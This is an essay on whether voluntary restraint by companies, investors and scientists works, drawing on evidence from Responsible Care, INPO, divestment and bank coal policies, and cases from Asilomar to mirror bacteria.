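In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. It had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and every member had to sign up.

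The codes required members to keep reducing their waste but set no amounts, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel members but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes, and competition law limited the penalties that rival companies could agree to impose on each other.

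King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

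The members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than was typical for their industries. A company with a poor record gains the most from sharing a programme's good reputation, especially if nobody checks what it does after joining. Poor performers are therefore more likely to join, which economists call adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses it alongside free riding as an obstacle to such programmes.

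Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

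Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the average yearly reduction grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the companies outside it. An association that looked only at its own members would have missed this difference and could have claimed a great success.

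Responsible Care's problem with emissions therefore arose earlier than the futility argument predicts. There is little sign that members restrained their emissions, so rivals probably had little restraint to undo. The programme may have done more for safety, since there is some evidence that members had fewer accidents than comparable companies.

The association made outside certification mandatory in 2005, which allowed researchers to test whether independent checks would make the programme effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at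 1,136 plants over the same years. One likely reason is that certifiers mainly examined how companies managed safety and pollution. A company with sound procedures can still pollute heavily if the code sets no limit on emissions.

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) lists a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of either change is due to the programme.

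### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects its members' plants against standards that the industry helps to write. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes these standards as more demanding than the minimum that the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires.

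INPO describes its methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Teams that include experts from other operators evaluate each plant about every two years. Operators were due to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, a team usually has about 20 members, and INPO grades every plant at a conference of the companies' chief executives. A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face peers whose own businesses might not survive another accident.

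A poor evaluation also raises what a member pays for insurance, because INPO sends its reports to the operators' collective insurer. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not reported it, INPO makes sure that the regulator finds out. It can also take its concerns to a company's board and suspend the company's membership. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that the regulator once responded by ordering a shutdown.

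| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Outside certifiers | INPO staff and experts from other operators |
| Cost of a poor result | Embarrassment | Possible loss of membership | Higher insurance rates, pressure from other chief executives, possible action by the regulator |
| Competition among members | Strong | Strong | Weak for much of its history |
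| Evidence of an effect | Members improved no faster than others | Certification made no detectable difference | Good safety record, but no non-members to compare |

INPO's effect is harder to measure because every American operator joined. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their reactors. INPO reports that the typical plant can now supply more than 93% of its maximum output, but some of that improvement might have happened without INPO.

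INPO's most important difference from Responsible Care seems to be that a bad inspection has consequences the operator cannot avoid, through its insurer or the regulator. Independent inspection cannot be enough, since Responsible Care added outside certification without measurable benefit. Peer pressure is probably not enough either. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster, cited analysis crediting Responsible Care's success more to peer pressure than to formal penalties. But chemical executives were already putting pressure on each other in the 1990s, when members' emissions improved no faster than non-members'. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes that effective programmes combine outside coercive power with impartial checks.

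Nuclear operators also gave up less by complying. Most sold electricity in protected local markets for much of INPO's history, so a cautious company did not lose customers to a careless one. Careful operation also makes them money, because a reactor earns nothing while shut down. An INPO executive told the journalist Francisco Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A company that screens orders for its DNA printer gets no similar benefit unless its customers or insurers insist on screening.

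New companies are now testing how far INPO depends on these conditions. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said it was too early to commit, or that they might join later. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company admitted to INPO itself (Nuclear Newswire, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Insurers may push others to follow, because they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor.

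Camacho also reported that the regulator's chair has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could weaken that culture if INPO works partly because its members fear the regulator.

### How refusing to invest is meant to work

Investors can also abstain by refusing to own or finance certain companies. Selling existing shares takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. The sale can affect the company only by lowering its share price. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors require for putting money into it. When this return is higher, fewer new projects are worth pursuing.

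In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner modelled when abstaining investors would change a company's behaviour. If some investors refuse to own polluting companies, the rest must hold more of those companies' shares than they otherwise would. That exposes them to more risk from a single group of companies, so they buy only at a lower price. A polluter cleans up once the low price costs its owners more than the clean-up would. With realistic figures, green investors in the model must control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reforms. Heinkel and colleagues estimated that they controlled at most 10% at the time. The pressure also weakens as companies reform, because the other investors have fewer shunned shares to absorb.

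A standard version of the calculation gives the rise in the cost of capital as approximately

P × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²).

P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, d is the shunned companies' share of the stock market, and s is the share of wealth held by investors who abstain. ρ is the correlation between the returns of shunned companies and those of other companies. If ρ is close to 1, the two groups' shares rise and fall together, so other investors can hold more of the shunned shares at little extra risk and need only a tiny discount to do so.

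Suppose the DNA company earns $10 million a year indefinitely and investors require an 8% annual return, so the company is worth $125 million. Let P be 6%, d be 40% and ρ be 0.95.

| Wealth held by abstaining investors | Rise in cost of capital, in percentage points | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005 | $0.07 million |
| 10% | 0.03 | $0.4 million |
| 20% | 0.06 | $0.9 million |
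| 50% | 0.23 | $3.6 million |

If screening would cost the owners $2 million, they would introduce it if half of all investors abstained, but not if only a fifth did. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), calibrated this relationship to actual markets and concluded that the effect is too small to change companies' investment decisions. They calculated that abstaining investors would need more than 80% of all wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. They also could not detect an effect on the cost of capital of companies whose ethical rating had changed.

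These estimates concern large, publicly traded companies. A start-up developing a new technology may depend on a few funds that understand the field, and it needs new money every year or two. If those funds refuse, the start-up may have no other source, whereas an established company can pay for the same project out of its profits. The estimates are therefore little help in judging whether investors can stop a technology at an early stage.

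### Selling shares or voting them

An investor who sells shares also gives up the right to vote them. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling with voting. In the paper's model, voting leads companies to make the choice that is best for society if most shareholders care even slightly about the public, while selling does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

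Suppose screening would cost the DNA company $1 million and prevent $5 million of harm to other people. A shareholder who owns 1/100,000 of the company would lose $10 if it screened. If she would give up $10 to prevent that much harm, she should vote for screening, and if most shareholders agree, the company screens. If she sells her shares instead, the buyer may care less than she did, and the next vote is slightly more likely to go against screening.

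The conclusion depends on what the other shareholders care about. If most care only about profit, a conscientious minority loses every vote. Broccardo and colleagues find that selling shares is then more effective than voting, although it usually still falls short of the best outcome. Shareholders also need voting power, but the founders of many technology companies keep control through special voting shares, and funds usually vote on behalf of the people whose savings they manage.

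Even if abstention raises a company's cost of capital, the company may respond by becoming more polluting. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied this in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, first circulated in 2022, using data on large American companies. They compared brown companies, whose emissions were high relative to their sales, with green ones, whose emissions were low. When capital became more expensive for brown companies, their emissions relative to sales rose considerably. When it became cheaper for green companies, their emissions hardly changed, since they had little left to cut.

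A company short of money tends to favour projects that bring in cash quickly. For a polluting company, this usually means running its existing plant harder and postponing cleaner equipment that would take years to pay for itself. Hartzmark and Shue inferred this effect from many kinds of financial pressure, and most of the companies they studied had no investors offering cheap finance in return for cleaning up. An investor who made that offer might get a better result. Their findings are therefore a stronger argument against shunning polluting companies than against financing them on strict conditions.

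### Banks that refused coal and banks that promised net zero

Banks may have more influence than shareholders because they supply new money and many borrowers have few alternatives. Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, studied banks that adopted policies against financing coal. Coal was already declining relative to other fuels, so simply comparing coal companies before and after the policies could mislead. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Finance Save the World?* (2023), describes how they measured the strictness and start date of each bank's policy and identified the banks each company already borrowed from. This let them compare companies whose usual lenders had adopted strict policies with companies whose lenders had not.

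Companies with stricter lenders had more trouble raising money, and they could replace only a limited amount of it through other banks or other kinds of finance. Their coal power stations were also more likely to close. ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal* gives the example of Whitehaven Coal, whose finance chief called its relations with banks robust in 2020 but complained three years later that outside funding was increasingly hard to find.

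The published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies have prevented 0.62 gigatons of greenhouse gas emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, or about six days of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions at recent rates. The figure is uncertain, since a January 2024 draft by Green and Vallee put it at one gigaton. The estimated reduction is still large for a voluntary policy aimed at one fuel, and it contradicts the claim that leakage is always complete.

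The evidence on broader climate pledges is much less encouraging. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, uses detailed records of bank lending in Europe to study banks that had pledged to bring the emissions they finance to net zero. Compared with banks that had made no pledge, these banks did not reduce their lending to the sectors they had named as targets. They also did not lend more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions, so the banks did not seem to be persuading customers to change either.

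The contrast may arise because some borrowers could replace a lender more easily than others. Green and Vallee point out that exit policies should raise funding costs, or cut some companies off altogether, if enough banks adopt them or if capital does not move freely. Suppose a coal company needs to refinance $1 billion and no bank will lend it more than $100 million, so it needs ten banks. If fifteen are willing to lend, five can withdraw without affecting the company, but if a sixth leaves, it is $100 million short and may have to close a plant. So many banks restricted lending to coal that some borrowers may have been unable to replace the loans they lost.

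A net-zero pledge usually covers many industries, including large companies with dozens of lenders and access to bond markets. A bank that refuses to lend to such a company expects another bank to take its place, so it would lose a customer without reducing emissions. It therefore has good reason to keep lending, whatever it has promised. If this is right, the expectation of being replaced stops banks from withdrawing, even if no bank is ever replaced.

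The pledges also differed in what they required. A ban on financing new coal mines is easy to check, since the bank either makes the loan or doesn't. A net-zero pledge sets targets years ahead for a whole portfolio and lets the bank decide how to meet them, much as Responsible Care let companies set their own goals for waste. Banks with net-zero pledges may have kept lending because the pledges did not rule out any particular loan. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally strict pledges covering borrowers with many lenders and borrowers with few.

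### Political pressure on banks and shareholder pressure on BP

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the main organisation behind such pledges, under United Nations sponsorship in April 2021. Its members promised to set targets for 2030 and align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. In October 2022, 19 American state attorneys general, nearly all of them Republicans, began investigating six large banks over their membership. Opponents claimed the alliance was an illegal boycott of energy companies, and Texas had passed a law that could exclude boycotting banks from state business.

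Between early December 2024 and early January 2025, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Banks in Canada, Japan and Europe followed. The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

The timing suggests that most of this pressure was political and legal. The departing banks faced no obvious threat from shareholders who thought the pledges had reduced profits. On the evidence of Sastry and colleagues, the banks had lost little business because of the pledges, so the alliance's end may have changed lending less than the headlines implied. But it removed a forum in which banks could have agreed on stricter rules later.

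BP's retreat is a better example of competitive investment pressure. In August 2020, the British oil company promised to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. It expected to achieve part of the cut by selling oil fields, which would keep producing under other owners. In February 2023, after a year of high energy prices and record profits, BP reduced the promised cut to 25%. In February 2025, it dropped the cut altogether and planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030. It also planned to spend over $5 billion a year less on low-carbon energy than it had intended.

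BP's shares had performed worse than those of its main rivals. Shortly before the 2025 announcement, news emerged that Elliott Management, an American fund known for demanding changes at the companies it invests in, had bought a large stake. No government ordered BP to produce more. But Elliott cannot be the whole explanation, because BP first weakened its promise in 2023, when oil had become more profitable and many renewable projects looked less attractive. Shareholders also disagreed. In April 2025, about a quarter of votes opposed re-electing BP's chair, partly because some investors objected to the retreat from its climate plans.

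BP is only one company in an established industry, and investors may treat a delay to a new product, such as an AI model, differently from a plan to shrink the main business. The two kinds of pressure also call for different remedies. BP's shareholders had reason to object to a cut by BP alone, since its rivals could sell more oil. If all the large oil companies had cut production together, prices would probably have risen and the shareholders might have been better off. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on output, and opponents of the banks' alliance made a similar legal argument against it. An agreement among rivals to hold back together would best protect a restrained company from its shareholders, but it is also the kind most likely to need a government's permission.

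## Technologies held back in the past

Statistical studies need many companies that face the same choice at about the same time. Decisions to leave a whole technology alone are too rare for that, so researchers collect individual cases. They can learn from a case who gave something up, what they lost by doing so, and what their rivals did next. But researchers have to choose which cases to include, and people remember some kinds of restraint much better than others.

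### How researchers choose cases

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but chose not to pursue it because it would have harmed other people. A company that drops a product to protect itself from lawsuits doesn't count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, then pick a promising one to investigate.

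By late 2023 the group had investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what each cost:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in countries that restricted it | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
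| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

These figures estimate the loss to society, which can be far larger than what any one actor stood to gain. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, at most a hundredth of the global benefit. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by having a vaccine two months sooner. He considers it unclear who could have collected the value in these cases, and thinks this is the best reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation.

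In two of the three cases, much of the restraint also came from law, which held back companies that might otherwise have gone ahead. Italy banned nuclear power, and Korzekwa estimates that American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Ethics boards, which must approve medical research on people, prevented most trials that would have infected volunteers.

Korzekwa's lessons are still useful, although he calls some of them very speculative. Social norms can outweigh large rewards, especially when enforceable rules support them. Small scientific communities have unusual influence early in a technology's development. Limiting use also slows development, because engineers normally learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them. He adds that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. They can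 therefore refuse a technology worth billions, since none of that money would go to them. The directors of a DNA printer company would find it harder to refuse, because their company would lose the revenue.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay surveys a much broader range of cases. He defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use, but his list also includes delays that nobody chose. For example, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. He also says that electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, although the batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. The essay doesn't estimate how much value was lost in these cases. Maas also keeps a longer list, which includes restraint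 that outsiders imposed, and rates the strength of each case by his own judgement.

Both projects look for technologies that somebody held back, so they cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed, which would also require counting the failures. Maas worries about successes that people have forgotten, but failures may be even harder to find, because historians write about the rival who built a technology rather than the engineer who refused to build it six months earlier.

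Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, use a somewhat fairer rule. They examine twelve moratoria, including some that settled nothing, and classify them by purpose: gaining time to study a risk, marking a partial victory in a moral conflict, or helping negotiators reach an agreement. This still omits proposed moratoria that nobody adopted. Herzog and Parson counted 18 proposals for climate engineering alone.

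### Geneticists who paused their own experiments

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, described her next experiment to a course on animal viruses. She planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, and Mertz gave it up.

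*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, another student in the same laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in 1973 to clone animal genes in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method. Mertz therefore lost a discovery by holding back, and her restraint delayed the field by about two years at most. But Morrow used frog genes, so the first such experiment was less alarming than the one she had planned.

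His success made other biologists more worried about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the two kinds of experiment that seemed most dangerous. Many objected, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium, which it describes as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

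The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for experiments they judged riskier. They still ruled out experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and experiments using more than ten litres of culture. The full moratorium had lasted seven months.

The moratorium was voluntary, but the scientists also had selfish reasons to support it. Herzog and Parson point out that a pause could prevent outsiders from imposing clumsier restrictions. Scientists also had little to gain from cheating, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. A company, however, can profit from a process it keeps secret.

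Commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* describes how Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, and how drug companies began to fund university laboratories. Also in 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. Most private biotechnology companies adopted them voluntarily, partly because Congress was considering stricter laws.

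Competition to develop a product put more strain on the rules. According to Yi, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. This is only one breach, but it happened when a valuable drug was in sight. Most products were still years away when scientists obeyed the original moratorium.

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubts that the same approach would work for later controversies, which often involve economic self-interest or deep moral conflict. In his account, the scientists settled the matter before lasting opposition could form. They also expected to resume their experiments. The risks turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within months of publishing them.

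Asilomar has since become the standard example of scientists governing themselves. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes its reputation as near-mythic. But the moratorium shows only that a small group of researchers can postpone work they are able and eager to do, for less than a year, if everyone expects most of it to resume.

### A weapon that one side gave up

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country had been developing them since 1943 and had built factories and stockpiles. It destroyed the stockpiles and converted much of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research.

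No law required the United States to give up its biological weapons. But its commanders found them hard to use, because germs act slowly and their effects depend on the weather, and the country kept its nuclear weapons. The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian government did not admit what had happened until 1992.

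This is weaker evidence of replacement than it first appears, because the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and would probably have continued if the Americans had carried on too. Nobody knows how much of its growth American restraint caused. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were also cheating. If so, the Soviets were expanding in response to an American programme that no longer existed, and inspections that proved it had ended might have reduced the expansion.

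American restraint on biological weapons has lasted for more than half a century, through several periods of great hostility, and a treaty and domestic law now support it. It did not depend on Soviet compliance, because the United States did not need the weapons for its security. The programme also had no shareholders, and the companies that had worked for it could not have sold anthrax to anyone else when the government stopped buying.

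### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. It became realistic after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA. In 2015 prominent scientists called for restraint, and an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

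Three years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Early restraint had failed because a single scientist with a modest laboratory disagreed with it, and his colleagues could not reverse the result.

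Yet he did not start a race. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019 but did not carry them out. Scientists from seven countries called for a global moratorium, and China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. At least 70 countries prohibit the practice. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications, which effectively rules out clinical trials there.

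Most scientists who abstain are therefore obeying the law as well as their consciences. Demand is also weak, because couples who risk passing on a serious inherited disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Editing would help the few who cannot, but it might also introduce errors that their descendants would inherit.

Investors have recently become more interested in embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure can be safe. Another American company, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Neither has announced a pregnancy. Their plans suggest that some investors expect the law to change or would consider working in a country that allows the procedure.

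Established companies, by contrast, have pushed for restraint, which suits their commercial interests. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and businesses in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members make treatments that alter a patient's own cells without affecting any children. These companies had little heritable editing to give up, and a scandal over babies harmed by it could ruin the reputation of their existing products.

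Technical difficulty may soon do less to hold back embryo editing. *Human Possibilities* reports that a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited disease-related genes in human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier attempts. The team used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Egli said the method was nowhere near ready for patients. The newsletter also reports that the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, who has called for a temporary moratorium for about a decade, has renewed that call.

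### Cooling the planet

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, which many governments could afford. The particles could cool the Earth within about a year, but they would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and they might shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer.

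For decades climate scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering, partly because they feared that governments would treat it as an excuse not to cut emissions. Then in 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an article that took the idea seriously. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. His colleagues' respect for him let Crutzen break a taboo that a less distinguished scientist might not have dared to challenge.

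Two planned outdoor tests of solar geoengineering were cancelled, though neither would have had any noticeable effect on the climate. In 2012 British researchers dropped a plan to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up, amid concern about the lack of rules for such tests and a patent application by people connected with the project. Harvard University planned to test balloon equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, but postponed the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

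AI Impacts argues that this opposition has held back the technology itself. Governments won't consider using it without evidence that it is safe, but opponents have blocked the experiments that could provide that evidence. A small group can have more influence over a technology by blocking experiments than by trying to stop governments after the equipment is ready.

Some of this restraint was voluntary, since no general law banned the experiments. Funders chose not to pay for them, and universities abandoned them. But there was also no customer for the technology. Its benefits would be spread across the world, so even a large oil company would gain too little to justify the cost and the public anger.

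Start-ups have begun to replace the scientists who held back. In 2022 the American company Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban. The company sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions, but it has released far too little sulphur dioxide to affect global temperatures. Stardust, a more serious venture with teams in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes the wider interest among technology entrepreneurs.

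This gives some support to the argument that restraint leaves a technology to less careful people. Harvard had an advisory committee and published its plans, whereas Make Sunsets asked nobody. Herzog and Parson had already observed in 2016 that, without public research programmes, isolated private experiments mostly provoked opposition, and scientists learned very little from them. But Stardust would need governments to pay for any large deployment, and those governments can still refuse.

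Public attitudes toward geoengineering are shifting both for and against it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that advocates increasingly present it as an emergency remedy for climate breakdown. That year, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that may include small outdoor experiments. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, so law has replaced voluntary restraint there.

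### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, three technology companies restricted their facial-recognition software within four days of one another. Critics had warned that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people and that police could use it against protesters. IBM announced that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

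This is the clearest case of voluntary restraint by businesses, because no law required it and the companies had the products, staff and money to continue. But they gave up very little. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments anyway. One of Amazon's best-known police customers, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had paid about $7 a month for the service. The announcements also earned the companies praise when many of their employees and customers were angry about police violence.

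Specialist suppliers kept selling face-matching systems to police forces. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France were already in the market, and Clearview AI, an American start-up that collects photographs from websites and social media, publicly reaffirmed that it would serve police. Clearview's database grew from about 3 billion images in early 2020 to more than 30 billion by 2023. These companies depended on police and government contracts much more than Amazon did, so they had more to lose by halting sales to police.

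Nobody has measured how much of Clearview's growth came from the withdrawals. The three companies had sold so little to the police that rivals had few sales to replace. Clearview's growth shows that the restraint did not stop the industry, but not that rivals replaced all the sales the three companies gave up.

Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft has kept its restriction. IBM's promise was narrower than many people had understood. In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that can match faces, and said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system would not be used for mass surveillance. Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for. The promises may have helped campaigners who wanted city and state restrictions, but several cities, including San Francisco, had already banned police use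 of facial recognition in 2019.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

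In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Some of them had been interested in building mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped.

She and her colleagues gave up a scientific ambition rather than a nearly finished product. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that a mirror organism would be enormously complicated and expensive to make, and that some scientists doubt whether anyone could do it soon. There is little commercial reason to make one. Individual mirror molecules could be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

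Scientists disagree about the research that could lead to mirror bacteria. The sociologist John Evans and four colleagues argue in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that a permanent ban on a technology that could also bring benefits might cause harm. They would rather have researchers stop at agreed points and decide whether to take the next step. In their slides for the National Academies, they accept that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but object that the warning in *Science* did not specify which earlier technologies scientists could continue to develop. That question is harder than whether to build the bacterium, because chemists who develop mirror enzymes for medicine could bring a mirror cell closer without intending to.

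Supporters of restraint are now trying to strengthen it. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes another workshop in October. According to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*, synthetic biologist John Glass has called for laws against creating mirror organisms.

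### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the restrained gave up | What rivals did | How long it lasted | What it rested on | Investment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: scientists worldwide | Seven months of valuable research | Complied | Seven months, then safety rules | Voluntary agreement, fear of stricter laws | Just beginning |
| Biological weapons: United States | A weapon of doubtful use | Soviet Union expanded in secret | Since 1969 | Government choice, low military value, later law | Large, but public |
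| Heritable genome editing: most scientists | A treatment that few couples need | One scientist broke ranks in 2018, start-ups are preparing | Since 2015, with one known breach | Law, safety risks, weak demand | Small, now growing |
| Solar geoengineering: scientists, funders and governments | Knowledge and an uncertain public benefit | Very little until 2022, then start-ups | Decades, but weakening | Norms, lack of funding and customers | Almost none until the 2020s |
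| Police facial recognition: IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | Very small sales | Kept selling | Since 2020 | Voluntary choice, low cost | Large |
| Mirror bacteria: leading synthetic biologists | A distant scientific goal | No known attempt to build one | Since 2024 | Voluntary choice, technical difficulty | Very little |

Except in the recombinant DNA case, the people who held back gave up something distant, unprofitable or of doubtful use to them. The geneticists gave up work that they could have done immediately and badly wanted to do, and their pause lasted seven months. None of the six cases shows companies giving up a large, immediate profit for years without a law forcing them to. Six cases are too few to prove that this is impossible, but the lack of an example limits what anyone can conclude from lists of successful restraint.

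Whether rivals stepped in depended largely on what they could gain and how easily others could punish them. The geneticists relied on the same journals, funders and colleagues, so anyone who ignored the restraint risked their career. He Jiankui was punished severely. Clearview risked much less by continuing to sell to the police, because its customers wanted the product and did not object to how it made its money.

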